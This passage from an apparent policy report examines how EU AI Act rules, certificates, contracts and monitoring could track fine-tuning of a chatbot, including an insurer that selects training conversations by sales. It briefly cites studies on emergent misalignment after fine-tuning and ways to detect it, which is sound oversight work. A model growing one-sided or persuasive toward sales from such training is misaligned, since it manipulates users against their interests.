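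The EU AI Act has a more flexible rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, though it won't apply until late 2027 or 2028. The provider assesses the system before putting it on the market and can describe the changes it expects to make. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that an update covered by that description is unlikely to require a new assessment, while an unforeseen change to the system's purpose or performance may.

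For the chatbot, a plan of this kind could allow further RL on maths and code with a list of approved graders. The certificate would lapse if the company added a grader, began training on user ratings or changed its instructions to raters. The company could continue its frequent updates as long as its logs showed only approved rewards. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment's scope, so an auditor should expect companies to ask for vague plans that allow almost anything.

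Two of Schnurr's examples show changes that a rule about training would not cover. In one, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change how a hiring system ranks candidates. The system's risks may change although its code and training data have not. In the other, a hospital's vendor improves a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's warning system uses those scores and may become less accurate, even though nobody has altered it. A chatbot could change in the same way if a separate model chose among its drafts and the company updated only that model.

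Schnurr also points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment that defines their purpose. A lapsing certificate for a chatbot would therefore have to set its own baseline, including the approved rewards, system prompts and rules for memories.

### Contracts and monitoring

A developer's contract could forbid deployers to train the model on sales, donations or users' ratings. It could also require them to keep their training data for an auditor and tell their own customers about the fine-tuning. The developer has some power to enforce these terms when deployers fine-tune through its API, because the job runs on its computers and it can refuse to serve the resulting model or delete it. The terms are harder to enforce once the developer has published the weights, because it may not know that someone has trained them further.

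Monitoring works best when a deployer uses RL and submits a grader, since the developer can read the grader's instructions and check whether they award a point for a sale. The insurer's supervised fine-tuning would be harder to recognise. Its 1,000 conversations might all be polite and accurate, and nothing in the file would show that the insurer had selected them from 20,000 based on who bought a policy. The developer would have to ask for the selection rule and a sample of the rejected conversations.

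*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends that API providers give customers access to checkpoints from during a fine-tuning job and tools for monitoring alignment. It may also be possible to identify risky jobs in advance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both studies concern broad misalignment, so a developer worried about persuasion would need a different test, such as asking the chatbot about contested subjects before and after each job and measuring whether its answers had become more one-sided.

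### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

The AI Act's duties to document a general-purpose model fall on its provider, usually the original developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies the model takes on those duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

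A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ operations for other general-purpose models.

A short RL run comes nowhere near either. Take a run on eight chips for two days, with each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

*8 × 172,800 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations*.

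The higher threshold is about 6,000 times that amount, and the lower one about 60 times.

The insurer's training job is even smaller. Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so for a single model we can just compare the amounts of text. If the chatbot's developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the insurer would have to use more than a third of that, or about 3.3 trillion. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, that is over three billion conversations, compared with the thousand the insurer used.

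The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it may change its approach. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's FAQ. A modifier who met the threshold would have to document only the modification, including any new training data. That would still be useful here, because the original developer's documents don't cover the insurer's selection of conversations.

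Below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines this way in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), with an exception for a modified model that a licensee puts on the market under its own name. That exception may not cover an insurer that uses the model only in its own sales chat. If it doesn't, the duty to document stays with the original developer, which may know nothing about how the insurer chose its data.

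The guidelines treat a developer's own updates differently. Everything the original provider does after the main pretraining run starts, including training after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but the chatbot legally remains the same model however many checkpoints follow, even though each has a different hash. A certificate therefore has to name the exact version it covers, because the model's legal identity doesn't show which rewards shaped the weights in use.

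The EU's Joint Research Centre has considered measuring changes in a model's behaviour directly instead of using a proxy such as computation. It found that thresholds are hard to set with either approach and called for experiments on how the proxies relate to behaviour. A behavioural test would be more likely than a computation threshold to detect the effect of training on the insurer's 1,000 conversations, but only if it included questions about insurance. A simpler way to protect the chatbot company's claim could be to require anyone who trains a model further to disclose what they rewarded and how they selected their examples, however little training they do.
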